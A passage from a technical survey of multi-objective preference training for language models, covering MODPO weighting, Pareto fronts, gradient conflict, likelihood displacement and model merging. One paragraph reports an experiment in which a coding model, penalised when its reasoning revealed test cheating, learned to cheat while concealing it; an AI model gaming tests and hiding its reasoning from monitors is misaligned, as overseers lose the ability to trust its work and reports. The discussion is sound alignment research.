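Responses to different prompts in a dataset switch at different weights. If these weights are spread evenly from 0 to 1, each increase of 0.1 switches the behaviour on about a tenth of the prompts, no matter how small beta is. The average score therefore changes steadily, even though behaviour on any one prompt may reverse almost completely within a narrow range of weights.

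This could be one reason why the results changed fairly gradually across the helpfulness and harmlessness sweep on PKU-SafeRLHF at β = 0.1. Incomplete training could also flatten the curve, because the models would not reach the extreme probabilities that are optimal for a small β. The published averages are not enough to distinguish the two explanations.

A threshold appears in the average only if many prompts switch at nearly the same weight. This is more likely with rule-based rewards that take only a few values. If a correct answer always earned 1 point and an extra tool call always lost 2, every prompt that needed one extra call for a correct answer would have the same reward gaps as the worked pair, and they would all switch at *w* = 0.667.

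For safety, the model's behaviour on individual prompts may matter more than its average behaviour. A small increase in the helpfulness weight could leave average harmlessness almost unchanged while making the model comply with one type of dangerous request that it previously refused. Developers would need to score such requests separately to notice the change.

### More weight can lower an objective's own score

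Applied to objective 1 itself, the slope formula gives

$$\frac{d}{dw}\,\mathbb{E}_w(r_1) = \frac{1}{\beta}\big(s_1^2 - \rho\,s_1 s_2\big)$$

where s₁, s₂ and ρ are again the rewards' standard deviations and correlation, now measured over the trained model's responses to a prompt. The slope is negative when ρs₂ is larger than s₁. In other words, giving an objective more weight lowers its own score if the other reward is closely correlated with it and varies more.

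The simplest case is *r*₂ = 2*r*₁. The combined reward is then

$$w\,r_1 + 2(1-w)\,r_1 = (2-w)\,r_1$$

Both objectives rank the responses in the same order, but objective 1 gives a weaker signal than objective 2, so moving weight to it weakens the combined signal. As *w* rises from 0.1 to 0.8, the multiplier on *r*₁ falls from 1.9 to 1.2. For two equally likely responses whose *r*₁ differs by 0.1, with β = 0.1, the chance of the better response falls from 87 to 77 per cent.

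Here the weight acts as a second beta and does not trade one objective against the other. The model at *w* = 0.1 scores higher on both objectives than the model at *w* = 0.8, but its KL divergence from the reference model is about twice as large (0.31 compared with 0.15). Training at *w* = 0.8 with a beta of 0.063 instead of 0.1 would give exactly the same model as training at *w* = 0.1.

Both scores can fall in this way and still be above the reference model's at every weight. *Uncovering Cross-Objective Interference in Multi-Objective Alignment* (Lu and Jiang, 2026) proves that a small training step improves an objective if its reward has a positive covariance with the combined reward. With *r*₂ = 2*r*₁, this covariance is (2 − *w*)s₁², which is always positive, so training improves both objectives at every weight, but less when *w* is high.

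The correctness sweep on HelpSteer shows this pattern, with both scores falling as the helpfulness weight rose but staying above the reference model's. MODPO does not put the two rewards on the same scale. If the training rewards were as closely correlated as the scores that Tsoi and Dönmez measured for the reference model's answers, the correctness reward would need to vary only about 2 per cent more than the helpfulness reward for the slope to be negative.

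The size of the fall is plausible too. The gain in helpfulness over the reference model was 0.081 at a weight of 0.1 and 0.047 at 0.8, which is 58 per cent as large. When training changes a model only a little, gains are roughly proportional to the multiplier on the reward, so a correctness reward twice as large as the helpfulness reward (*r*₂ = 2*r*₁) would give 63 per cent. With less repetition in the answers, however, the gain fell only from 0.078 to 0.065, which would fit a ratio of about 1.3. Since the ratio can be chosen to fit each result, neither match is strong evidence.

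This explanation is untested, and there are several reasons for caution:

- The formula describes the average over sampled answers, but Tsoi and Dönmez scored one greedy answer per prompt.
- Their correlation compares answers to different prompts, not different answers to the same prompt.
- MODPO's gradients are larger at low helpfulness weights, so those models may move further in the same number of steps.

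Halving the correctness margin and repeating the sweep would directly test whether a difference in scale caused the decline. If it did, the decline should shrink or reverse. Reporting the KL divergence at each weight would also help, because under both the scale and the gradient explanations, the low-weight models should have moved further from the reference model.

### Do weighted sums miss part of the Pareto front?

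A common criticism of weighted sums is that no choice of weight can reach some of the best compromises. Vári-Kakas, Park and Tagasovska (2026), in *MGDA-DECOUPLED*, argue that fixed weights cannot reach balanced solutions where the Pareto front is not convex. *One Model for All* (2026) makes the same argument. *AI Alignment Breaks at the Edge* (2026) makes the strongest version of it, that policies in concave or discontinuous regions "cannot be recovered by changing weights alone".

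Suppose three models score (10, 0), (4, 4) and (0, 10) on two objectives. None dominates another, so all three are on the Pareto front. The middle model's weighted sum is 4 at every weight, while the better of the other two always has at least 5. No weight selects the middle model, because it lies in a dent in the front.

But a language model can give different answers to the same prompt. A policy that behaves like the first model half the time and like the third model the other half has average scores of (5, 5), so it dominates the middle model, and allowing such mixtures removes the dent.

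A mixture of any two policies, π and π′, follows π with probability *a* and π′ otherwise. Its expected reward on each objective is exactly the weighted average of theirs. Its KL divergence from the reference model is at most the weighted average of theirs, because KL divergence is a convex function of the policy. The combinations of the two rewards and the divergence that some policy can match or beat therefore form a convex set.

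At any point on the outer surface of a convex set, a flat plane can touch the set without cutting into it. The slope of the plane gives a weight for each reward and a penalty for divergence, which correspond to *w* and beta. So if every possible policy is allowed, each Pareto-optimal combination of rewards and divergence is optimal for some *w* and beta, counting the limits where beta goes to zero or infinity. Sweeping *w* with beta fixed follows only one curve across this surface, so some compromises may require changing beta as well.

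Others have proved versions of this result for expected rewards alone. *Panacea* (2024), which trains one language model to serve many weights, includes a proof that linear scalarisation recovers the whole front when the model can represent every policy. Qiu, Zhang and colleagues explain in *Traversing Pareto Optimal Policies* (2024) that the result holds for reinforcement learning with stochastic policies, which choose at random among actions, but not in general for deterministic ones.

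Vári-Kakas and colleagues combine DPO losses rather than rewards, so their setting needs a separate argument. For any pair, the DPO loss is a convex function of the difference between the two responses' log-probabilities. If training could set the log-probability of every response freely, up to the rescaling that makes probabilities add up to 1, the trade-off between the attainable losses would also be convex, and weighted sums of the losses would reach every best compromise. Under both arguments, non-convexity has to come from the network's inability to set every probability independently.

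### What a real network changes

Real networks have a limited number of parameters, and the policies they can represent do not form a convex set. Averaging two models' parameters does not average their probabilities. The criticism of weighted sums may therefore be correct for a particular network, even though it is wrong for policies in general.

A dent in the front would also remove the guarantee of smoothness. If a network could represent only the three models in the example, all equally far from the reference model, the best choice would switch from (0, 10) to (10, 0) at *w* = 0.5. So a dent can cause both a missing compromise and a sudden jump in scores, even with perfect training and a positive beta. In the papers that make the strong form of this criticism, the argument rests on general results from optimisation and doesn't include a measurement of such a dent in a language model's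 front.

Small values of beta may make this problem worse. *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (2026) analyses models trained to produce valid outputs when the network cannot represent the ideal policy. It predicts qualitatively that, as beta falls, any advantage in validity eventually outweighs closeness to the reference model, which pushes training towards policies that produce very few different outputs. If two such policies were nearly tied, a small change of weight could switch the optimum from one to the other.

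A developer can fill a dent without a new training method by keeping two models and choosing one at random for each prompt. In the example, this gives average scores of (5, 5). The developer has to store two models, or one model with two small adapters.

Imperfect optimisation can also look like a dent in the front. Vári-Kakas and colleagues illustrate their method with two losses that have the same best solution. Training with equal weights reaches it in 1,201 steps, compared with 265 for their method. Since the two losses share a best solution, no compromise between them is needed, and the example shows only a difference in speed. *Reward-free Alignment for Conflicting Objectives* likewise criticises weighted losses because their updates may fail to improve every objective, which is a problem with how training proceeds rather than with the shape of the front.

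Experiments by Lu and Jiang suggest that the starting model matters a lot. They trained small models with reinforcement learning to solve mathematics problems accurately, concisely and clearly. On Qwen2.5-1.5B-Base, accuracy fell from its peak under nearly every method of combining the objectives. On Qwen3-1.7B-Base, with the same training procedure, most methods improved all three objectives, though a plain weighted sum did not. Lu and Jiang suggest that training can stall when a model gives little probability to the best answer. This does not prove that optimisation problems caused the difference, because changing the starting model also changes the Pareto front when divergence from that model is penalised.

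Even a perfect network can achieve good average rewards without giving balanced answers. Suppose three equally likely responses have rewards of (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.4, 0.4). At equal weights and β = 0.1, the optimum gives 42 per cent to each extreme response and 16 per cent to the compromise. The average reward on each objective is 0.48, compared with 0.4 for always giving the compromise. But if the extremes are a dangerous answer and a useless refusal, a developer may prefer the compromise every time. *AI Alignment Breaks at the Edge* makes the related point that a weighted sum lets a gain in helpfulness offset a safety violation that should be non-negotiable. Changing the weight cannot prevent such offsetting, because it comes from adding the rewards together.

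### As beta approaches zero

The range of weights over which the model switches from B to A in the worked pair shrinks in proportion to beta. The chance of A goes from 10 to 90 per cent as *w* rises by about 0.015 at β = 0.01, and by about 0.0015 at β = 0.001. In the limit as beta approaches zero, the model always writes B below *w* = 0.667 and always writes A above it. At exactly that weight the combined rewards are tied, so the KL-penalised optimum keeps the reference model's odds between the two responses, however small beta is.

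The best attainable combined reward varies continuously with *w*. Measured relative to B, it is 0 up to *w* = 0.667 and 3*w* − 2 afterwards, so only its slope changes suddenly where the behaviour changes. *The Max-Min Formulation of Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (2024) proves that without regularisation the optimal value is always made up of straight pieces like these. A developer who monitored only the combined reward could miss a complete change in behaviour.

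The Pareto front also becomes angular. *Computing the Exact Pareto Front in Average-Cost Multi-Objective Markov Decision Processes* (2026) shows that, for a standard class of decision problems without a KL penalty, the front lies on the boundary of a convex polytope (a shape with flat faces) whose corners correspond to deterministic policies. With two objectives, the front consists of straight edges between corners. For most weights, the optimum is a corner, and the mixtures along an edge are all optimal at the same single weight.

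Weighted sums therefore still cover the whole front, but the weight no longer controls where on an edge the model ends up. Qiu and colleagues make this distinction and therefore prefer another way of combining objectives. With a positive beta, the weight does determine the model's position in the ideal case, because each weight then has a single optimum, which moves continuously between the corners as the weight changes.

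Xu uses the jumps that occur without regularisation to explain abrupt changes in trained models. In one published experiment, researchers penalised a coding model when its written reasoning revealed that it was cheating on tests. The model learned to cheat without revealing it. Xu acknowledges that it is unknown how much the penalty changed the reward, so the experiment does not show that a small change was enough. The researchers also added a new penalty rather than changing the weights on existing objectives.

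## Which training faults cost more than the trade-off requires?

No model at the same distance from the reference model can improve on an exact weighted-sum optimum in one objective without doing worse in another. Real training can fall short of that optimum for reasons unrelated to conflict between the objectives. A developer who mistakes the resulting degradation for a trade-off may change the weight when the training procedure needs fixing.

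### Dividing by a small weight

MODPO divides its logit by *w*, the weight on the objective that supplies the preference pairs. This multiplies the gradient by 1/w and the margin by (1 − w)/w.

| Weight (w) | Gradient multiplied by | Margin multiplied by |
|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 1.25 | 0.25 |
| 0.5 | 2 | 1 |
| 0.2 | 5 | 4 |
| 0.1 | 10 | 9 |
| 0.01 | 100 | 99 |

In the worked example, A's margin is −2, so at w = 0.1 the logit for A starts at 18. A label that favours A then contributes almost no gradient, while a label that favours B contributes ten times the maximum for any pair in ordinary DPO. At w = 0.01, even a margin of 0.1 gives a logit of magnitude 9.9, which σ maps to a probability very close to 0 or 1. Early updates therefore depend much more on the margin's sign than on its size, and a small error that reverses the sign affects them as much as a large, correct margin does.

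The division does not make the optimum more sensitive to errors. If the reward model overestimates a margin by 0.5, the logit at w = 0.01 is off by 49.5, but the optimal β·d is off by only 0.495. Any damage happens during training, because the number of steps is limited and every update changes parameters that all the pairs share.

AdamW, the optimiser Tsoi and Dönmez used, also removes part of the effect. It divides each update by a running measure of recent gradient sizes, so a constant factor of 10 or 100 mostly cancels. But one large gradient after several small ones can still cause an unusually large step.

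Small weights may also keep the model from learning much from pairs on which the objectives disagree. If a pair's single helpfulness label favours A but its margin strongly favours B, its gradient at w = 0.1 is close to zero. The model then has to learn from other pairs to avoid responses like A. A developer who puts most of the weight on safety would lose the examples that show most directly when safety should override helpfulness. This is an inference from the formula, not an experimental result.

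Saha, Halder and colleagues (2026), in *Can Safety Emerge from Weak Supervision?*, ran into large gradient updates in their first MODPO runs. They gave helpfulness, which supplied the pairs, a weight of 0.01 and safety a weight of 0.99. To stabilise training, they removed the division by *w*. In the notation used here, the loss becomes

$$\mathcal{L} = -\,\mathbb{E}\,\log \sigma\big(\beta d - (1-w)\,m\big)$$

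As before, the loss is lowest when the logit equals g₁, so the optimum is now β·d = g₁ + (1 − w)·m. With an accurate margin, the two losses compare as follows at w = 0.01:

| Loss | Multiplier on the helpfulness gap | Multiplier on the safety gap | Helpfulness's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| MODPO | 0.01 | 0.99 | 1% |
| Without the division | 1 | 0.99 | 50% |

Removing the division therefore turns a setting that weights safety far above helpfulness into one that weights them almost equally. Suppose response A is better than B by 1.5 on helpfulness and worse by 1 on safety. MODPO's optimum is β·d = −0.975, which favours B. Without the division, the optimum is +0.51, which favours A, the less safe response.

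For any *w*, the new optimum is the same as MODPO's with a weight of 1/(2 − w) and a beta of β/(2 − w), so the effective weight on helpfulness cannot go below one half, whatever *w* the developer chooses. Saha and colleagues' printed equations also multiply the margin by beta, which MODPO does not. If their code does the same, safety counts for even less. At β = 0.1, for example, helpfulness would have about 91 per cent of the total weight.

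Two other changes would reduce the gradients without moving the optimum. The first is to multiply the whole loss by *w*, which cancels the factor of 1/w in the gradient, though this may achieve little with AdamW for the reason given above. The second, which is better if both objectives have preference labels, is to take the pairs from the objective with the larger weight. If safety has a weight of 0.99 and the pairs come from its labels, the loss divides by 0.99 and multiplies the helpfulness margin by about 0.01, so neither factor makes the gradient large.

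It is unclear how small *w* has to be before dividing by it does harm. Zhou and colleagues found similar training accuracy curves for MODPO and DPO, and concluded that the extra terms do not compromise stability. Their smallest non-zero weight was 0.1, so this does not contradict what Saha and colleagues saw at 0.01. Accuracy is also weak evidence of stability, because it measures how many pairs the model orders correctly and not the size of the updates. In Tsoi and Dönmez's correctness sweep with the longer training limit, the model at 0.1 had the best scores, so dividing by 0.1 did no obvious harm there.

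A developer can check for this fault by recording the size of the gradient before clipping at each weight and looking for rare, very large values. A stronger test is to retrain the lowest-weight model with the roles of the objectives swapped. In theory the two versions have the same optimum, so if one scores better on both objectives without moving further from the reference model, the other is degraded.

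### Rewards on different scales

A weighted sum of rewards depends on the units of those rewards. Abdolmaleki, Huang and colleagues showed this in *A Distributional View on Multi-Objective Policy Optimization* (2020), three years before DPO, using reinforcement learning on a very small problem. An agent chooses once between going up, right or left, and each choice earns a reward on two objectives. Going left, for instance, earns 1 on objective 1 and 4 on objective 2. The trained agent went up with equal weights, right with a weight of 0.9 on objective 1, and left with a weight of 0.9 on objective 2.

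The researchers then multiplied every reward for objective 1 by 20, so that going left earned 20 and 4. The agent now favoured going right, the best choice for objective 1, even when that objective had a weight of only 0.1. If *k* is the factor by which one reward has grown, the weight that would have had the same effect on the old scale is

$$w_{\text{effective}} = \frac{k\,w}{k\,w + 1 - w}$$

With k = 20, a weight of 0.1 acts like 0.69 and a weight of 0.5 acts like 0.95. Equal influence would require a weight of about 0.048.

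Whether this is degradation depends on which weights the developer tries. In the ideal case, each model is still the best one for some weight, but not for the weight it was labelled with. A sweep at 0.2, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.8 would have effective weights on objective 1 of 0.83, 0.93, 0.97 and 0.99. All four models would sit at one end of the Pareto front, and a developer choosing among them would give up much more of objective 2 than necessary.

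The same may have happened in one of Abdolmaleki and colleagues' harder tasks, in which a simulated humanoid had to run fast while using little energy. When they multiplied the energy penalty by ten, none of the weighted-sum policies ran well any more. A smaller weight on the penalty might have fixed this. Their own method, which limits how far each objective can change the policy, still produced fast runners.

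In MODPO, the mismatch arises between the preference labels and the margin. Loss weighting avoids this mismatch because a label records only which response is better, but a similar problem arises if the objectives have different numbers of pairs. If a developer pools the data and one objective has three times as many pairs as the other, equal weights give the objective with more pairs three quarters of the total loss. Vári-Kakas and colleagues prevent this by repeating examples from the smaller datasets, so that every training step includes a batch for each objective.

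Scale is easy to check before training. The developer can sample several responses to each prompt from the reference model and compare how much the two rewards vary among them. If one varies 20 times as much as the other, for example, the developer can use the formula to find the effective weights. Dividing each reward by its standard deviation puts them on a comparable scale, but this is a convention and does not determine how much each objective should matter.

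### Gradient conflict

Two objectives have a gradient conflict when the parameter change that improves one makes the other worse. Suppose a model has two parameters, and the direction of fastest improvement is (1, 0) for objective 1 and (−0.6, 0.8) for objective 2. A small step changes an objective roughly in proportion to the dot product of the step and that objective's direction. The dot product of the two directions is −0.6, so a small step in objective 1's direction makes objective 2 worse.

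A weighted step may help both or only one:

| Weight on objective 1 | Combined step | Effect on objective 1 | Effect on objective 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | (0.20, 0.40) | +0.20 | +0.20 |
| 0.8 | (0.68, 0.16) | +0.68 | −0.28 |

Both objectives improve at any weight between 0.375 and 0.625. Outside this range, one gets worse even though a step that improves both exists.

A long gradient acts like a large weight. If objective 2's gradient were five times as long, (−3, 4), equal weights would give a step of (−1, 2), which helps objective 2 and harms objective 1. A group of similar objectives has the same effect. Four objectives with the direction (1, 0) and one with (−0.6, 0.8), all equally weighted, give the same step as a weight of 0.8 on objective 1 in the table. Vári-Kakas and colleagues illustrate this danger with a diagram in which four objectives such as helpfulness and coherence outweigh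 harmlessness. The diagram shows a possibility and does not report measured gradients.

We should expect the gradients of two objectives to conflict late in a successful run, so conflict alone is not a sign of bad training. At the optimum of a weighted loss, the weighted gradients add up to zero, so they point in exactly opposite directions unless both are zero.

Gradient conflict can occur even when both objectives prefer the same response. For a single pair, the gradients oppose each other whenever the model's implied probability lies between the two objectives' preference probabilities. If 73 per cent of labellers prefer A on one objective and 60 per cent on the other, the gradients agree at first but conflict once the model's probability for A passes 60 per cent. Tsoi and Dönmez suggest that a high conflict rate produces conflicting gradients, but their measure counts only opposite labels,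 so it would miss this case.

*Reward-free Alignment for Conflicting Objectives* has the most direct evidence that conflict between objectives can reduce quality more than the trade-off requires. It compares loss weighting with RACO, a method that adjusts the combined gradient when objectives conflict. On the task of writing good but short summaries, RACO's Pareto front lay outside that of loss weighting for both a Qwen and a Llama model. The same data could therefore produce better models, so the trade-off doesn't explain all of the quality lost under loss weighting.

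The paper also proves that, under standard assumptions, RACO can converge only to points where the gradient of the ordinary weighted loss is zero. RACO therefore cannot converge to a better solution than loss weighting can, and the two methods would have the same scores if both found the best solution. The gap must come from how far training progressed or the path it took. However, RACO's combined gradient can be up to 40 per cent longer in these experiments, so its models may simply have moved further from the reference model. Comparing the methods at equal KL divergence would show whether this explains the gap.

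### Objectives that converge at different speeds

The example in which Vári-Kakas and colleagues needed 1,201 steps with equal weights shows how the lengths of gradients can slow training down. It has two parameters, θ₁ and θ₂, and two losses:

$$\mathcal{L}_1 = \theta_1^2 + (\theta_2 - 1)^2, \qquad \mathcal{L}_2 = 20\Big(e^{(\theta_1^2 + \theta_2^2 - 1)^2} - 1\Big)$$

Both losses are zero at (0, 1). Training starts at (0.8, −0.2), where the losses are almost equal, at 2.08 and 2.16, but their gradients have lengths of 2.9 and 23.4 by our calculation. The gradients also conflict, since the angle between them is about 138 degrees.

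With equal weights, the second gradient dominates and quickly pulls the parameters to the circle of radius 1, where L₂ is zero. They then move slowly along the circle towards the solution. A developer who stopped after 300 steps would see one objective fully satisfied and the other lagging, and might conclude that the two are incompatible. Training for longer would help, as would raising the weight on the lagging objective.

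The evidence for this problem is much weaker in language models. Vári-Kakas and colleagues trained Gemma-2-2b on four UltraFeedback objectives and compared its answers with the best answers in the dataset. Equal weights did slightly better than the reference model on all four objectives. Their own method, MGDA-Decoupled, had a higher net win rate (wins minus losses) than equal weights on every objective, but only by 0.3 to 0.7 percentage points. Unequal convergence therefore did little harm, if any, to the model with equal weights. However, these objectives seldom conflict. In Tsoi and Dönmez's version of the data, helpfulness conflicts with each of the other three on only 16 to 19 per cent of pairs. The gap might be larger for objectives that conflict more often, such as helpfulness and harmlessness.

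Training can be stopped too soon if only the combined loss is monitored, because that loss may look flat while one objective is still improving slowly. Plotting each objective's loss separately on held-out pairs would show this. The decisive test is to continue training at the same weight. If the lagging objective catches up and the other does not get worse, the earlier shortfall came from stopping too soon.

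### When preferred responses become less likely

Some faults of DPO occur even with a single objective, and the weight may make them worse. The DPO loss depends only on the difference between two log-ratios, so it can fall while the preferred response becomes less probable. In the carpet example, training could have reached the same difference of 3 by lowering response A's log-probability from −40 to −45 and B's from −42 to −50. The loss would be identical, but the model would write A about 150 times less often than before. The lost probability must go to responses outside the pair, and the labels contain no information about those responses.

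Razin and others named this likelihood displacement in *Unintentional Unalignment* (2024). When they trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct to refuse unsafe requests, its refusal rate fell from 74.4 to 33.4 per cent because probability moved from the preferred refusals to harmful answers. They traced the effect to pairs whose two responses have very similar internal representations in the model, such as two differently worded refusals.

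In *Rethinking DPO*, Cho, Oh and colleagues (2025) explain why training tends to work mainly by lowering the probability of the rejected response. They consider a reference model that gives the preferred response a probability of 0.4 and the rejected one 0.1. Raising the preferred response's probability to 1 would add only 0.9 to the difference in log-ratios, whereas lowering the rejected response's probability to 0.001 would add 4.6. As the rejected response's probability approaches zero, so does the loss, almost regardless of the preferred response's probability.

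They also criticise a common remedy, which adds a second loss that directly rewards a high probability for the preferred response. At typical settings (β = 0.1 and a coefficient of 1), the added term pushes up the preferred response's probability at least ten times as strongly as DPO does, which can move the model far from its reference. Their alternative, Bounded-DPO, replaces the rejected response's probability in the loss with a mixture of the trained and reference models' probabilities. Driving the rejected response's probability to zero then reduces the loss by only a limited amount. For a single pair, they prove that the preferred response keeps at least a fixed share of its original probability as long as the loss falls at every step. With an equal mixture, that share is one half.

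All of this work uses one objective, so the connection to objective weights is our inference. Under loss weighting, a higher weight on harmlessness gives the harmlessness pairs more influence. If many of those pairs contain two similar refusals, raising the weight could make refusals less likely and the model less safe. In conflicting pairs, where each response is preferred on a different objective, displacement that makes both responses less likely could reduce the scores on both objectives.

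Standard DPO training already computes the log-probabilities needed to check for this fault. For each weight, a developer can plot their averages for preferred and rejected responses separately, using each objective's pairs. If the preferred responses on one objective become steadily less likely as its weight rises, the next step is to sample answers and see what has replaced them. A small decline alone is weak evidence of a fault, since the model may have shifted probability to other good answers.

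### Training too long on the same labels

Over-optimisation occurs when a model keeps improving on the measure it trains on while its real quality declines. In DPO, the model's own log-ratios serve as an implicit reward, which can be wrong just as a separate reward model can. Rafailov and others found in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) that quality first rises and then falls as DPO moves a model away from its reference, and that the decline often begins before the first pass through the data is complete.

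*Margin Adaptive DPO* (Rho, 2025) draws on earlier work to describe one cause. If every label for a pair favours the same response, the observed preference rate is 100 per cent, which only an infinite reward gap would produce. DPO therefore keeps widening the gap, although with less and less force. This happens with every pair that has only one label, even if a second labeller would have disagreed.

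For MODPO, this suggests that training length can change the balance between the objectives. If *z* is the logit training has reached on a pair, then β·d = w·z + (1 − w)·m. In the worked example, *z* should stop at 1, the true helpfulness gap. The table shows β·d if training instead fits a label for A too closely.

| Weight on helpfulness (w) | z = 1 (correct) | z = 3 | z = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | −1.4 | −1.0 | −0.6 |
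| 0.5 | −0.5 | +0.5 | +1.5 |
| 0.8 | +0.4 | +2.0 | +3.6 |

At equal weights, the model should favour B, the more harmless response, but a model that has overfitted this label favours A. The shift grows with *w*. A pair labelled the other way would shift in the opposite direction, so overfitting amplifies the helpfulness labels, including mistaken ones, relative to the harmlessness margin. Two models with the same weight could differ in harmlessness because one trained for longer. In a real network, pairs share parameters, which limits how closely training can fit each label. The size of the effect is unknown because the experiments on over-optimisation in DPO did not vary an objective weight.

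More recent evidence on how much overfitting matters is mixed. Rho's method uses a reward model to strengthen the training signal on close pairs, which have a small reward gap, and weaken it on easy pairs, which have a large one. On a summarisation task with a 7-billion-parameter model, its net win rate was about 5 points higher than that of the strongest alternative at ordinary sampling temperatures. Most of the gain came from strengthening the signal on close pairs. Weakening it on easy pairs, which is meant to prevent overfitting, mattered mainly for greedy decoding. In this experiment, learning too little from close pairs seems to have harmed ordinary DPO more than overfitting to easy ones.

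A higher beta limits how far training can go wrong. Vári-Kakas and colleagues used 0.5 because training was unstable at lower values, while Tsoi and Dönmez used 0.1 throughout. Models from sweeps with different betas may therefore overfit by different amounts, even at the same objective weight.

Scoring versions of each model saved during training would distinguish over-optimisation from a trade-off. If a later version is worse on both objectives than an earlier one, the extra training degraded the model. If harmlessness keeps falling at a fixed weight after accuracy on held-out helpfulness pairs has stopped improving, the model is probably fitting noise in the labels. Repeated tests during training, like those of Zhou and colleagues, could also show whether the balance between objectives drifts, if the records include dominated versions.

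## Can good weights be found without training a model for each?

A full weight sweep trains a separate model for each setting, and the number of settings grows quickly with the number of objectives. In steps of 0.1, two objectives have 11 possible settings, three have 66 and four have 286. Developers can avoid most of these training runs by reusing a few trained models, or by training one model that takes the weight as an input.

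### Choosing from a few trained models

If the conflict rate is low, the choice of weight may make little difference. Otherwise, the simplest procedure is to train models at a handful of weights, score them all, discard the dominated ones and choose from the rest by score. Suppose a developer has the PKU-SafeRLHF models at weights of 0, 0.2, 0.4, 0.6, 0.8 and 1, and wants the most helpful one with an average cost below 6. That is the model at 0.4, which has a reward of 2.42 and a cost of 5.82.

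A developer may also want a compromise that falls between two trained models. In their coverage study, Tsoi and Dönmez tested two ways of getting one without more training. Nearest-model selection uses the trained model whose weight is closest to the target. Parameter merging averages the two neighbours. The models differ only in their adapters, small sets of extra parameters that a technique called LoRA trains while the original model stays frozen. For a target *w\** between trained weights *w*ₗ and *w*ᵤ, the merged adapter is

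$$\Theta = (1-\lambda)\,\Theta_\ell + \lambda\,\Theta_u, \qquad \lambda = \frac{w^*-w_\ell}{w_u-w_\ell}$$

All five targets were halfway between trained weights, so λ was always 0.5. Each table cell gives reward, then cost. The last column is the plain average of the neighbours' scores.

| Target weight | Trained directly | Merged model | Nearest model | Average of neighbours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
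| 0.1 | −0.22 / 2.53 | −0.90 / −0.29 | −2.24 / −2.37 | −0.63 / −0.14 |
| 0.3 | 1.24 / 5.54 | 1.41 / 4.37 | 0.99 / 2.10 | 1.71 / 3.96 |
| 0.5 | 3.46 / 7.94 | 3.51 / 8.09 | 2.42 / 5.82 | 3.45 / 7.84 |
| 0.7 | 3.54 / 10.58 | 5.09 / 10.86 | 4.47 / 9.86 | 5.14 / 10.81 |
| 0.9 | 4.75 / 11.97 | 6.81 / 12.42 | 5.80 / 11.76 | 7.14 / 12.48 |

With the target of 0.5 left out, the nearest model's reward differed from the directly trained model's by 1.06 on average, and the merged model's differed by 1.11. For cost, the mean gaps were 2.32 for the nearest model and 1.18 for the merged model. Choosing from only three trained models (0, 0.5 and 1) gave larger gaps, 2.01 for reward and 2.79 for cost.

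Merging's advantage on cost depends on how ties were broken in nearest-model selection. Every target was halfway between two models, so both were equally near, and Tsoi and Dönmez chose the one with the lower weight. Choosing the higher weight would have given mean gaps of 2.10 for reward and 0.78 for cost, so nearest-model selection would have beaten merging on cost but lost clearly on reward. A target close to a trained weight would probably favour nearest-model selection more than these midpoints do.

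The gaps may also be mostly noise. If repeated runs at one weight have a standard deviation of about 1 point, as the scatter in this sweep suggested, two direct runs at the same weight would differ by about 1.1 points on average, which is roughly merging's gap on both scores. But the noise estimate comes from the same eleven models, so only repeated training could confirm it.

Closeness to a directly trained model is also an imperfect measure of quality. At targets of 0.1, 0.7 and 0.9, the directly trained model scores worse on both objectives than one of its neighbours. At 0.7, the merged model's reward is 1.55 higher than the direct model's, and its cost is only 0.28 higher. The study treats the difference in reward as an error, though many developers would prefer the merged model.

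### What a merged model can miss

In this experiment, every model made by merging parameters scored close to the average of its neighbours, within 0.33 on reward and 0.41 on cost. A method that behaves like this will miss a sharp change between the neighbours. Suppose cost is 2 at a weight of 0.4 and 10 at 0.6, with a sudden jump somewhere in between. A model trained at 0.5 would have a cost of about 2 if the jump is at 0.55, and about 10 if it is at 0.45. The merged model would have a cost near 6 in both cases, because its neighbours are the same.

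In the ideal case, the policies at neighbouring weights contain enough information to locate the change, because the logarithm of the optimal policy is linear in *w* apart from the rescaling factor. For the worked pair at β = 0.1, the log-odds of response A are −2 at a weight of 0.6 and +4 at 0.8. Their average is +1, or a 73 per cent chance of A, which is exactly the optimum at 0.7. Averaging the two chances (12 and 98 per cent) would instead give 55 per cent.

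Merging could therefore reproduce a sharp change that comes from the rewards and beta, if averaging parameters also averages log-probabilities. In a neural network, this holds only for small parameter changes. LoRA adds a complication because it stores each update as a product of two small matrices, and averaging the matrices separately does not average their products. Merging also cannot reproduce a training fault that appears only at the intermediate weight, such as a run that starts producing endless answers.

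A missed jump is mainly a problem for prediction, since a developer who deploys a merged model can test that model directly.

### Merging models trained on one objective each

*OrthAlign* (2025) describes a baseline called a DPO soup, in which developers train one DPO model per objective and average the models' parameters in proportion to the objective weights. Two objectives therefore need only two training runs, however many weights a developer wants to try.

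The same linearity explains why this could work. If combining the models with coefficients λ₁ and λ₂ combined their log-ratios in the same way, the result would be

$$\log\frac{\pi}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}} = \frac{\lambda_1 r_1 + \lambda_2 r_2}{\beta} + \text{constant}$$

When the coefficients add up to 1, this is the exact optimum for the weighted sum of rewards. But two models trained on different objectives are probably much further apart than neighbouring models in a sweep, so the assumption is less safe. Language models also rescale their probabilities at every token rather than once per response, so even averaging their log-probabilities token by token gives only an approximation.

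*LEMUR* (2026) reports a case outside language modelling where interpolating between models failed. It trained two control policies for a simulated running animal from the same initial parameters, using teachers who weighted two objectives 60:40 and 40:60 respectively. Although the teachers' preferences were fairly similar, interpolating between the policies did not give adequate compromises. The paper suggests that interpolating works only if fine-tuning leaves both models in a region of parameter space where the points between them also perform well. Models fine-tuned from the same capable language model are more likely to meet this condition than policies that learn a skill from scratch.

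LoRA may make this condition harder to meet. *OrthAlign* describes a merging method called KnOTS, whose developers found that updates from different tasks line up less well with LoRA than with full fine-tuning. KnOTS transforms the updates into a shared space before merging them.

Another variant, Bone Soups, trains each model on a mixture of the objectives, such as 70:30 and 30:70, before merging. Lee and colleagues found that it gave better fronts than ordinary soups on BeaverTails, using reinforcement learning for both. For some mixtures, though, including the 60:40 that the original Bone Soups paper recommends, the front collapsed, meaning that changing the weight hardly changed the scores. This is possibly because the merge has to extrapolate. To represent a weight of 1, it needs coefficients of 3 and −2 with models trained at 0.6 and 0.4, compared with 1.75 and −0.75 with models trained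 at 0.7 and 0.3.

### Tangent-space fine-tuning

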